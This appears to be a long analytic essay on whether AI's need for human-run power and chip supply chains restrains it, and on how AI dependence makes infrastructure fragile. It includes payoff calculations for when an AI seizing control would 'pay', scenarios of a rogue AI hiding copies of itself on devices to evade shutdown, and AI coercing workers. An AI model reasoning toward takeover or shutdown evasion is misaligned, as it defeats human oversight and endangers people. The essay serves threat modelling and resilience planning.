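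The reassurance combines the claim that an AI with long-term goals has a reason not to harm the people it needs with the claim that people can stop an AI by withholding what it needs. Either could be true without the other. People can cut the power to a faulty program that has no goals. An AI that knows it needs people may still have spread too widely to be shut down.

### How much upkeep AI needs

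AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone would be committing suicide. Its electricity comes from a grid whose parts break, and people make and install the replacements. Most large models run on graphics processors that last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in existence, and only a few companies can perform each step.

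Much of the necessary knowledge isn't written down. Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate how much this matters in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Lee imagines every employee of the semiconductor industry vanishing while the machines and textbooks stay. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on people who know, for example, which settings a particular machine needs. In *Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng argues that an AI couldn't obtain this knowledge by force, since even complete surveillance wouldn't reveal why an expert senses that a production run has gone wrong. On this view, any superintelligence will need willing workers for at least another decade.

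Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks unwritten knowledge is less of an obstacle. Chip companies would profit from training AI on these tasks, and a more capable AI could work out the rest by experiment. It might not have to copy today's industry either, because that developed to make chips cheaply. Electron-beam machines, which draw circuits directly onto a chip, are far too slow for mass production but much simpler to build, and an AI with no competitors could use a great many of them.

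AI Impacts replies that an AI couldn't be confident of any of this without practising first, and that people would notice it making chips or running a grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. That is true today, but it will be less true if companies hand their factories over to AI for ordinary commercial reasons, because its practice will then look like normal business.

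### Whether seizing control would pay

A simple calculation can test the claim that dependence restrains an AI. Suppose an AI expects to run for 30 more years under human control and values each year at 1 unit. If it seized control, it would value each year at 5 units, but its hardware would last only 5 years because nobody would maintain it.

value of staying under control = 1 × 30 = 30

value of a successful seizure = 5 × 5 = 25

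The AI would not benefit from seizing control, even if it were certain to succeed. But if robots could keep the hardware running for 20 years, a successful seizure would be worth 5 × 20 = 100. If a failed attempt is worth nothing, because people switch the AI off for good, an attempt with a chance p of success is worth 100p, which exceeds 30 when p is above 30%.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) uses the same comparison in a game-theoretic model. It subtracts the value of staying peaceful from the value of confrontation, which gives −5 in this example without robots. If the difference is zero or more, the game has no stable peace, because people who expect the AI to choose confrontation will want to shut it down first. The model assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, but nobody can currently read an AI's valuations this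 way.

The calculation also assumes that the AI has long-term goals and acts on a correct estimate of its chances. The AI is assumed to expect to run for 30 years if it behaves, and to value the last year as much as the first. The calculation further assumes that after a seizure nobody maintains the hardware and the AI does not learn to do so itself, and that the AI loses everything if an attempt fails. The table shows the effect of changing some of these assumptions one at a time.

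| Change to the example | Staying under control | Successful seizure | Chance of success above which seizure pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 25 | Never pays |
| Robots keep the hardware running for 20 years | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| People go on maintaining it for all 30 years | 30 | 150 | 20% |
| The AI's developer will replace it in 2 years | 2 | 25 | 8% |
| Each year counts for 10% less than the year before | 9.6 | 20.5 | 47% |
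| The AI has a 10% chance of learning to maintain its hardware before it fails | 30 | 37.5 | 80% |

The assumption of 30 years of service is the least realistic, since developers now replace their models every few months. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, points out that a system that expects to be replaced soon may take large risks. A system that counted its successor's achievements as its own would have less reason to take them, but a developer can't rely on a system seeing its successor that way.

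The last row also weakens the argument. If the AI learns to maintain its hardware in time, it gains another 25 years at 5 a year, or 125. A 4% chance of this would raise the value of a successful seizure to 30 (25 + 4% × 125). So an AI that was sure of winning would find seizure worthwhile even if it thought it had only a small chance of learning to maintain its hardware.

If an AI killed everyone, it would keep running for far less than five years. Its processors might last that long, but most power stations would stop within days or weeks without staff or fuel deliveries. Its dependence on people therefore gives it a strong reason not to exterminate them, at least for now, but a much weaker reason not to take control of them.

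### Faults, mistakes and coerced workers

An AI's need for electricity can restrain it only if the AI takes that need into account when choosing what to do. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* counts an AI as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to a takeover. A controller that adds too much of a chemical to a town's water because of a bad sensor reading has made no such prediction, and its need for electricity does nothing to prevent the error. The first claim is therefore irrelevant to most of the failures that a utility has to worry about.

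An AI that does calculate can get the answer wrong. If it believed its robots could keep the hardware running for 20 years when they could manage only 5, it would attempt a seizure with a 40% chance of success. The attempt would be a mistake by its own standards, but people would suffer too. AI Impacts concedes that murder-suicide exists among humans and deserves some thought here.

The most serious gap is that an AI could coerce or persuade the workers it needs. Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, says AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for important physical tasks. The table's third row describes this case. If people keep maintaining the hardware, the AI's dependence on them hardly restrains it.

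How feasible this is depends on how many workers the AI needs and how skilled they must be. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. AI Impacts thinks it would be hard to secure the cooperation of so many people across the world. If the number fell to a few thousand, Cotra argues, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. Lee doubts it will fall that far because the work is scattered. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, for example, somebody has to be there.

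The workers might not need much expertise. In Rodriguez's interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, one possible step towards a robot economy is for superintelligent AI to coach unskilled people through construction work over their phones. Some workers might not know they were working for an AI, because a technician who receives a normal salary and sensible instructions has little reason to ask whether a person wrote the instructions.

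*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is more hopeful. It models an AI that is hostile, greedy and stronger than people, and that chooses between trading with them and stealing from them. When people can move between rival AIs, each AI has a reason to limit its theft, because its victims would otherwise leave and its future income would fall. When people can't leave, they can threaten to produce only enough to live on, so the AI does best by taking only some of what they make. This is a reason to expect an AI to keep its workers alive, though it would still steal from them. The threat also stops working once the AI no longer wants what people produce.

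Dependence could also work without any calculation by the AI. If people restore well-behaved systems after failures and leave the others switched off, the well-behaved ones will become more common, much as breeders make dogs tamer. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* finds that this selection can favour AI whose goals match ours, but only while AI still needs people to restore it. People must also be able to tell good behaviour from imitation, which is hard when models recognise that they are being tested.

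### Cutting off what an AI needs

The second claim doesn't depend on an AI's motives, so it covers malfunctions as well as hostile goals. Gruetzemacher lists five "survival dependencies" that people could attack: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution. An AI would need all five to operate worldwide, but could survive in one region with only some of them.

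Cutting off the things AI systems need from people would stop them at very different speeds. A computer stops as soon as it loses power, unless it has a backup supply. Closing the chip factories would not stop existing systems for years, because their chips would keep running. AI's dependence on a handful of irreplaceable factories makes it look most helpless in the long run, but is almost useless for stopping it in an emergency.

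Gruetzemacher sorts emergency measures into three classes according to how much infrastructure they disrupt.

| Class | What authorities would do | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitor more closely, isolate particular systems, close at most one data centre | The services that ran there |
| 1 | Shut down computing clusters or whole cloud regions, cut networks, disable robots | Much of digital life, and possibly deliveries of goods if it lasts for days |
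| 2 | Shut down power and production over wide areas | Medical care, food and water, probably for billions of people |

The step from class 0 to class 1 is large, because if closing one data centre can't contain an AI, it has probably spread to many. Gruetzemacher suggests using each class only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measure would cause. By that rule, class 2 makes sense only if people are about to lose control of their future altogether. Leaders would need to be extremely sure of this, and they may not be able to become sure quickly.

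The Texas blackout of February 2021 gives some idea of the harm. The grid operator cut power to millions of homes during a winter storm to keep the grid from collapsing. The state counted 246 deaths from the storm, about two-thirds of them from cold. The blackout lasted a few days in one state, and help was available from outside.

For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that reset quickly, like the rules that halt trading when share prices plunge. If AI agents at several utilities start reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, a breaker can disconnect the agents while engineers find out why. If the breaker fails, the agents should stay disconnected. Utilities could install these breakers now with little political opposition.

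An AI that resists people is a harder problem, because stopping it doesn't get rid of it. In Gruetzemacher's example, an AI hides pieces of itself on many consumer devices, along with a small program that follows the news. When the authorities appear to be relaxing their restrictions, the program reassembles the AI. This is speculative, and the AI would first have to steal many passwords. But if authorities can't rule it out, they have to keep networks closed for longer or replace the equipment, and the shut-off does more damage each day it lasts.

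### Stopping an AI that has spread worldwide

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three options the United States could use, alone and at short notice, against a hostile AI that had already spread around the world.

| Option | How it would work | What it would cost people | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Nuclear explosions in space damage electronics on the ground | Power, communications and computing across whole countries, and a risk of nuclear war | Buildings shield the computers inside them |
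| Internet shutdown | Authorities disable the systems that direct traffic, or disconnect the cables | Finance, public safety, traffic control and some industrial control | Traffic can take other routes |
| AI tools | Specialised programs starve the rogue AI of computing power or hunt it down | Less than the others, unless the tools also escape control | The rogue AI may defeat them |

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion is strong enough to damage computers only over a fairly small area. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States with a strong field, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the field tenfold, and large computing centres are often well shielded. The explosions might do more damage to the public power grid than to the AI's computers. Other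 nuclear powers could also mistake them for the start of an attack.

The internet has no central off switch, but the system that translates website names into numerical addresses comes close. It depends on thirteen root servers run by twelve organisations, nine with headquarters in the United States and the rest in allied countries. If all the servers went down, most lookups would fail after about a day, when stored copies expired. People would lose most of the web, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but the AI could still use the remaining connections.

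Vermeer considers AI tools more promising but highly speculative. A program strong enough to beat a rogue AI might need the same independence that made the rogue AI dangerous.

The paper concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, so people should concentrate on prevention and on agreeing plans with other countries in advance. This conclusion doesn't cover local measures such as cutting power to a data centre. Vermeer deliberately left those out, and thinks they would probably be better when authorities know where the AI is.

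### Deciding in time

RAND also tested how officials might use these powers. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, starting in spring 2025, with players as senior members of the US National Security Council. The players first learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had done it and were spreading around the world and taking over factories.

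In every run, players wanted to shut down the infected machines and take vulnerable infrastructure offline, but they judged the government poorly equipped to do so. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was even possible, and many of the robots might have come from foreign manufacturers. Some suggested that off switches would have to be physical parts of the machines. The players also didn't know how their emergency measures would affect the economy and the public.

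Not knowing who was responsible made things worse. If China had launched the attack, players wanted to prepare for a confrontation elsewhere, such as over Taiwan. If rogue AI had launched it, they needed China's help to lock down networks, and they could hardly do both. But they found some steps that made sense in either case, including isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

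Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. The exercise therefore shows what informed people think they would lack in a shut-off, not how a real one would go. But Somani, Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in developers' safety plans, which set no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response (*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, 2025). They also warn that containment may not work if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

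### Electricity as a safety lever

Among the possible shut-offs, cutting power to particular data centres is fast and causes tolerable disruption. A developer can copy a model quickly, and smugglers can move chips across borders, but a site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs substations, transformers, cooling and permits, which take years to arrange and are hard to hide. The utility that connects such a site is also well placed to ask what will run there.

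Some computing customers already have arrangements with utilities to cut their electricity use when needed. In Québec, cryptocurrency miners on a special tariff must cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Google has agreed with American utilities to reduce its data centres' demand by up to a gigawatt at critical times. Both arrangements exist to protect the grid, but they show that operators can identify in advance which computing can stop.

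A regulator could build on this by requiring large AI sites to separate AI training from services that hospitals or banks rely on, and to install breakers that staff can open by hand. Two hours' notice may be fine on a cold evening, but emergency rules would need to allow much shorter notice for an AI that can copy itself elsewhere in minutes.

AI's dependence on supply chains run by people might also help them notice a problem before anything goes wrong. An AI that has to secure power, fuel and cooperative staff before it can safely act has more to prepare, and each preparation gives people another chance to notice.

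Cutting off an AI's electricity has serious limits, however. Many data centres have backup generators, and some developers are building their own power stations, so disconnecting a site from the grid may not shut it down. An AI may also run at several sites, some of them abroad, or on computers too small to stand out. Grid operators can't judge whether a model is dangerous, so another authority would have to decide, and a government could abuse the power to silence a critic or favour a company. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that those with the authority to switch an AI off may hesitate if essential services rely on it.

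Gruetzemacher therefore wants countries to prepare for the side effects of a shut-off by securing food, medicines and backup power. Leaders are more likely to order a shut-off if they know people will survive it. Gruetzemacher also thinks a believable threat of a shut-off would deter an AI from trying to take over. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) is sceptical about deterrence, because a rogue AI may not weigh threats as a government does, and would be less vulnerable once it had its own computing or energy. The supplies would also help in an ordinary blackout, so they are worth having even if deterrence fails.

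### When machines can do the repairs

Robots would weaken both claims. They would make a seizure more attractive by keeping hardware running without people. They would also make a shut-off less effective if an AI could use them to repair a severed line or restart a power station. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) adds that people able to repair infrastructure may be scarce after an attack if robots have taken over much of that work.

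Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon AI systems could become "self-sufficient", meaning able to keep themselves running and growing if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance within 20 years below 10%, gives 50 years as a middle estimate, and sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Part of the disagreement is about robots' bodies. Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, perhaps tens of thousands, and Cotra thinks the robots mostly lack intelligence, which is improving fast. If output started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, it would pass 10 million a year after ten years. Lee replies that robots' hands are still much worse than ours and that a robot needing repair every week doesn't replace a worker. Lee also recalls seeing delivery robots that worked well on a university campus six years earlier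 and still aren't everywhere. This is good evidence that useful machines can spread slowly, but there is far more to gain from automating chip factories than from automating lunch deliveries. Cotra also allows for a route without humanoid robots, in which a superintelligent AI designs tiny machines that copy themselves, though nobody can say when that might happen.

Designers and regulators can deliberately keep AI systems dependent on people in some ways. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues favour specialised robots over general-purpose ones. Gruetzemacher proposes robots with a hardware check that stops them working unless human-controlled equipment regularly renews their authorisation. Large power systems would keep a physical shut-off that no cyberattack could bypass, and restarting them would take two people on site. These measures would preserve people's ability to stop an AI even after it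 no longer needed them for repairs. But if only one country adopted them, it would still be exposed to robots and power stations elsewhere.

Both debaters would watch the number of humanoid robots, their cost, how easily people can repair them and how good their hands are. Lee treats humanoids as the main warning sign. If factories mostly buy specialised machines and employ people for the remaining 1% of the work, AI will still need those people. Cotra would rather map the whole supply chain, from mines to power stations, and track how many people AI still needs.

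Planned Obsolescence defines three stages of automation. An industry reaches "adequacy" when machines alone could produce any output, however little, "parity" when removing the AI would slow it more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. For the industries that make and power AI, adequacy is the stage to worry about, because from then on an AI might survive without us. These industries could reach adequacy unnoticed, because companies would still employ millions of people if production were far better with them. Employment figures would therefore overstate how much AI still needed people.

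A more direct measure of AI's dependence on people would be how long a chip factory or power station can run with nobody inside and nobody giving it instructions. Owners could test this in planned trials, and strikes and epidemics sometimes provide partial evidence. A short trial wouldn't show failures in parts that wear out over years. But if the running time rose from hours to months across the whole supply chain, people could no longer count on AI needing them.

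## What people lose when supply chains depend on AI

AI still needs people to run its power stations and chip factories, but Pendleton and colleagues point out that the companies that supply its electricity, water and telecommunications increasingly rely on AI themselves. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports that regulators see new risks to critical infrastructure in this reliance.

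A company that embeds AI keeps the savings, but other people suffer much of the harm if something goes wrong. One model may fail at many companies at once, a failure at one company may spread to others, and a whole industry may lose the ability to work without AI.

Suppose a wholesaler could keep a backup ordering system for $100,000 a year. The backup would prevent expected losses of $60,000 a year for the wholesaler and $300,000 for its customers. Together they would gain $260,000 a year, but the wholesaler would lose $40,000, so it has no financial reason to keep the backup. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) borrows the term "security externality" for this kind of problem, in which one firm's choices expose others to harm. Jackson adds that even a careful firm may not pay for protection if it expects a careless partner to disrupt its business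 anyway.

### When every supplier fails on the same day

Suppose a factory buys a part from five suppliers, any one of which could meet its needs, and each fails to deliver on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, all five will fail on the same day once in ten billion days (0.01⁵), or about once every 27 million years.

Now suppose all five plan their production with the same AI model, which causes a tenth of each supplier's failures. Each supplier still fails on 1% of days, but on 0.1% of days the model fails and stops all five. The factory then receives no supplies roughly once every three years.

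Each supplier's record is the same in both cases, so the factory can't discover the danger by checking suppliers one at a time. Adding a sixth supplier wouldn't help if it used the same model. A second model would help, provided it is really separate.

| Arrangement | Chance that all five fail on a given day |
|---|---|
| No shared causes | 1 in 10 billion |
| All five use one model | 1 in 1,000 |
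| Three use one model and two use another | About 1 in a million |
| As above, but a tenth of each model's failures come from a cloud service that both use | About 1 in 10,000 |

With two models, one or the other fails on about 0.2% of days instead of 0.1%, so the factory loses two or three suppliers at once twice as often as it used to lose all five. It should usually accept these more frequent but smaller losses, because it can manage with the suppliers that remain.

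The table's last row is probably closer to reality than the one above it. Thapa and colleagues define an AI supply chain as everything needed to build and run a system, including training data, model weights, software libraries, cloud providers and update channels. Two companies with different AI vendors may share several of these without knowing it. Different models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one public leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

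Ordinary software has already caused a shared failure on this scale. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The update called for a 21st input value, but the program supplied only 20, so it tried to read memory it shouldn't have and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the affected computers couldn't start properly to receive a fix, so staff had to repair them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Jackson cites estimates of more than $5 billion in losses for American firms and about $13 billion worldwide.

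Microsoft estimated that CrowdStrike's update hit 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. The losses were so large because many of CrowdStrike's customers were big organisations that other people relied on. Each customer had chosen sensibly, since the software had a good record and protected them from attackers. Computers running other operating systems kept working, which is some evidence that using a mix of systems helps.

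An AI model that many plants share could be easier to repair than those computers. If it runs in the vendor's data centre, the vendor can restore the previous version for everyone at once. But a fault in the model could be harder to notice than a crashed computer. If a planning model began to underestimate demand by 5%, its orders would still look reasonable, and hundreds of companies might run down their stocks before anyone compared results.

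After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing such updates to its customers in stages. An AI vendor can do the same by updating a few plants first and waiting. This works well against faults that appear within hours, but a vendor would have to wait weeks to catch the planning model's error.

### How a small failure becomes a large one

A failure in one place can also spread to others. The sociologist Charles Perrow explained why this is so hard to prevent in *Normal Accidents*, his 1984 book about nuclear plants, chemical works and other hazardous technology. He argued that a system is prone to large accidents if it has two properties, and Jackson quotes his description of them at length.

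One property is interactive complexity, which means failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. In Perrow's example, two parts happen to fail together, starting a fire and silencing the fire alarm. Engineers can add another alarm afterwards, but it is one more part that can interact with the rest. The other property is tight coupling, which means things happen quickly, people can't stop the process or isolate the failed part, and there is no other way to keep production going.

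A university is complex, but its parts are loosely coupled. If the timetable system fails, lecturers can still find a room and teach, so the trouble stays small. Perrow thought some accidents were inevitable in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, however good its safety devices were. He called these accidents "normal" because they result from how the system is built, not because they happen often.

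Jackson expects AI agents to make both properties worse, because companies are adding them to systems that are already complex, and agents act faster than people can follow. AI may also cause such an accident without any part breaking, by carrying out instructions that seemed clear and producing a result nobody expected. *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon*, a March 2026 OECD report that Jackson cites, suggests that AI already contributes to failures in widely used systems.

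AI may also be least reliable once a failure has begun to spread. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI designed for statistical uncertainty will handle cascading failures poorly, because a crisis departs from what its training assumed. A grid model may have been trained on thousands of hot afternoons, but none when three power lines and the telephone network failed together. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore recommend bounded autonomy.

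Perrow's pessimism has critics. Researchers led by Todd La Porte at Berkeley studied air traffic control, nuclear power and aircraft carriers, which are complex and tightly coupled but have few serious accidents. They credited constant training, backups for important tasks and a culture in which junior staff can stop an operation. Perrow's followers can answer that a long safe record may be partly luck, which makes the theory difficult to refute. Jackson, drawing on later research on reliable infrastructure, recommends that operators decide how much variation in AI behaviour their system can tolerate and widen that range only as fast as they learn. A utility can follow this rule whether or not Perrow was right that serious accidents are inevitable.

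### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. US regulators later found that at 2.32 pm a mutual fund company had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the main American share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

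High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on to one another. In one 14-second period, their programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Trading volume soared although there were few real buyers, and the fund's program sold faster as volume rose. The fall spread to ordinary shares because traders buy and sell the contracts and shares together. Some shares briefly sold for a penny and others for $100,000. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%.

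Whether such a loop runs away depends on how much other programs trade in response to the fund's program. Suppose they trade N contracts in the next minute for every contract it sells, and it then sells another 0.09 × N. If N is 5, an initial sale of 1,000 contracts causes further sales of 450, then about 200, then 90, and the loop dies out. If N is 15, it causes sales of 1,350, then about 1,820, then 2,460, and the loop keeps growing. The tipping point is at N = 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11. The loop can run away without a fault in any of the programs, and somebody who tested them separately would probably have passed them all.

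At 2.45 pm an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, buyers returned and the price of the futures began to rise. Individual shares had no such safeguard, and many kept swinging wildly for several more minutes. A safeguard on one part of a connected system doesn't protect the rest. Regulators later introduced pauses for individual shares.

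People still disagree about the cause. The exchange said the fund's sales were too small a part of the market to explain the collapse, and US prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulation that contributed to it. But the feedback and the recovery after the pause are well documented, and they are the parts of the episode most relevant to supply chains.

Purchasing agents could form a similar loop. Suppose agents at fifty water companies respond to longer delivery times for chlorine by ordering more of it. The extra orders lengthen delivery times further, so the agents order still more. This already happens slowly when people place the orders, a pattern called the bullwhip effect, but agents could do it in an afternoon. Jackson suggests rate limiters, such as a maximum number of orders per hour, which would also stop a single agent from mistakenly entering thousands of orders for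 one part.

Pausing the chlorine market for a day would do no harm if every water company had a month's supply, but might cause shortages if each had only two days' supply. A safe pause therefore depends on spare stock. On a power grid, generation has to match demand every second, so nobody can pause the whole system while engineers work out what to do. Operators can only disconnect parts of it, and they need reserves ready to replace what they cut.

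The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) warns that interruptions at data centres could set off cascading failures in other critical systems. Recovery could be especially slow where data centres and those systems depend on each other. If a grid operator needed AI to restore power and the AI's data centre needed that power to run, neither could restart without help. Batteries and generators can break this deadlock if someone has identified it beforehand. Facebook had a similar problem in October 2021, when a faulty command cut off its data centres and also disabled the internal tools its engineers normally used to fix outages.

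### Why it gets harder to switch back

A manufacturer that installs a good AI ordering system can become dependent on it without ever deciding to, through a series of reasonable savings. At first its planners check the orders, and the warehouse holds 20 days of parts. After a year without serious mistakes, paying planners to check looks wasteful, so the company doesn't replace those who leave. Better forecasts allow it to hold less stock. The AI's analysis then shows that one supplier would be cheaper if it got all the business, so the company drops the second supplier, which sells its machines.

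If the company later has to switch the AI off, the shortage will last roughly as long as the company needs to resume ordering without AI, minus the days of stock it holds. The figures below are invented, but each cost saving either lengthens the time needed to resume ordering or reduces the stock.

| Stage | Days to resume supply without AI | Days of stock | Days of shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is new and planners check its orders | 2 | 20 | 0 |
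| The planners have left | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| The company has also cut its stock | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| The second supplier has also gone | 90 | 5 | 85 |

In the last row, the manufacturer may need the second supplier because its remaining one relies on the same AI. Each stage brings real savings, which appear in the next quarter's accounts, but the growing shortage doesn't show up until somebody turns off the AI.

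This also makes the company slower to act on a warning. Suppose a dangerous fault would cost $10 million if the company let it run. If switching the AI off costs $100,000, the company should do so once it thinks the chance of such a fault is above 1%, but if switching it off costs $5 million, that threshold rises to 50%. Its managers may be just as careful as before, but dependence has made it rational for them to keep running a system they strongly suspect is dangerous. An emergency shut-off ordered by the government would face the same problem at many companies at once.

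Two attacks on ordinary computer systems show the value of being able to work manually. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, the utilities restored it within hours by sending staff to substations to close the breakers by hand. In March 2019, ransomware disabled computers across the Norwegian aluminium maker Norsk Hydro. Many of its plants kept running on paper and manual controls, in some cases with help from retired workers who remembered how. The attack still cost the company tens of millions of dollars. Both recoveries depended on manual controls and on people who knew how to use them. Those skills fade when staff no longer use them, so they may be lost before the controls are.

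### The argument from gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this worry from companies to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the future without any AI trying to seize power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
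2. AI may become a cheaper or better substitute for people in nearly all of these roles.
3. Companies and countries that decline to substitute AI will lose ground to those that do.
4. As institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and strikes or boycotts lose their force.
5. Losses in one area weaken people in others. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their wealth on changing laws, for instance, and the new laws can speed up automation.
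6. Eventually people may be unable to reverse the change, even if most of them want to.

Oil-funded states give some support to the fourth step. A government that gets its revenue from oil needs less from its citizens, and many such governments answer to them poorly. But Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a healthy democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found the oil. The comparison suggests that losing economic importance is dangerous for people but doesn't necessarily end their influence, especially if the law protects them beforehand.

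Some critics think people won't lose control if AI systems do what their owners want, because owners can ask the AI to help them keep it. Kulveit and colleagues reasonably reply that each owner can get exactly what it asks for while the group gets something nobody wanted. The manufacturer's AI did nothing wrong when it recommended dropping the second supplier, but if every manufacturer takes the same advice, the industry has no spare suppliers left. Better-behaved AI doesn't solve this, although it could help people notice the problem and negotiate a solution.

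The third step is more doubtful, because competition can also preserve alternatives. A supplier that keeps delivering during an outage wins customers from those that stop, and an insurer may charge it less. This works only if buyers can tell which suppliers have a working fallback, and if outages happen often enough for the fallback to pay for itself before the supplier goes out of business. If an outage happens only once in twenty years, a supplier may never recover what it spent preparing for it.

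Law can fill this gap. Most members of the International Energy Agency have to hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, which few companies would do on their own. In 2019, when Sweden had nearly stopped using cash, its parliament decided to require the largest banks to keep providing cash services, partly so that people could still pay in a crisis. A country can therefore protect a fallback after the market has started to abandon it. But Sweden acted while it still had banknotes, and a country that waited until nobody could run a water plant without AI would find it much harder to restore that ability by law.

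The early steps of the argument are convincing for supply chains. Companies do give up spare capacity when it costs money and seems unnecessary, and competition makes it hard for any one company to keep it. The last step, in which the losses become permanent, is much more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen, but they don't show that voters and governments would fail to act at every point.

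### Acting before dependence sets in

*Load-Bearing*, which Pendleton and colleagues published on 3 December 2026 after a year of research, raises a similar concern about timing in American infrastructure. In a January 2024 paper, the same researchers warned that much of daily life depended on a few huge cloud companies, and several large outages have since shown that the risk was real. They now see AI investment concentrating in a handful of companies too, with few safeguards for the worst risks. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave people fewer chances to step in during a failure or change course later.

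What people lose when an AI system fails depends on the industry. Pendleton and colleagues write that a model failure at a bank may send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, while the failure of an AI-enabled control system at a utility may cut off power or water. They mainly recommend that federal and state governments, businesses and other organisations hold AI to the practices engineers already use to introduce risky technology into critical systems.

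They also argue that the AI boom is strong enough to bear the cost of resilience. That is plausible for the industry, which is investing hundreds of billions of dollars. But AI companies and their investors hold most of that money, while a small water utility would have to pay for its own manual valves and spare staff. Unless governments or contracts move some of the money to the utility, the boom could continue without making it any safer.

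*From Code to Concrete*, a separate article by Kolasky, who co-wrote the study, makes the more specific proposal to map, harden and stress-test the systems that make AI possible, so that one failed component doesn't cause a systemwide outage. Mapping should come first, because a company can't reduce its dependence on a cloud service if it doesn't know that its suppliers share it. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, argues that no single company can defend against weaknesses that span several companies. It wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure and to organise more information sharing.

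The American government has already moved some way in this direction. *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* (Geller, 2026) reports that US cybersecurity strategy has shifted from prevention towards resilience in recent years.

Jackson argues for the same shift on competitive grounds. Governments usually treat AI as a race to build the most advanced system first. Jackson compares this race to a sprint before a marathon, in which countries collect the benefits of AI year after year and suffer its accidents. The country with the largest total benefit after subtracting the harm from accidents wins overall. Jackson finds that neither America's AI Action Plan nor China's main AI strategies treat the ability to manage AI risk as a source of national advantage, although both include measures to reduce that risk.

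In Jackson's illustration, a country that gets advanced AI late can still overtake the leader if its accident costs are 5% lower. The size of the effect depends on how high accident costs are. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, and the second country starts ten years late.

| Leader's accident costs a year | Leader's net gain a year | Follower's net gain a year | When the follower overtakes, counted from the leader's start |
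|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 810 years |
| 80 | 20 | 24 | 60 years |
| 98 | 2 | 6.9 | 14 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | It is ahead from the beginning |

The argument is therefore strong if losses from accidents cancel out nearly all of AI's benefits and weak if those losses stay small. Jackson acknowledges that resilience matters less in the favourable scenarios and presents it as a hedge, because nobody knows which scenario will come. The illustration also leaves out harm that the leader's accidents do to the follower before it has any AI of its own. When countries share networks, one country could be harmed by others' failures and get nothing in return, so even a country that rejects AI has a reason to invest in resilience.

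Most of these resilience measures also work in an emergency when nobody knows who caused the failure. That uncertainty delayed players in RAND's crisis exercises, but a utility can start its manual pumps without resolving it.

### Second models, spare stock and drills

Companies can reduce all of these costs, but no single measure works for all of them.

| Measure | Shared failure | Spreading failure | Difficulty of switching back |
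|---|---|---|---|
| Different AI models at different companies | Large reduction, if they don't share a cloud service or training data | Small reduction, and the models may interact in new ways | Some reduction, if a company can change models quickly |
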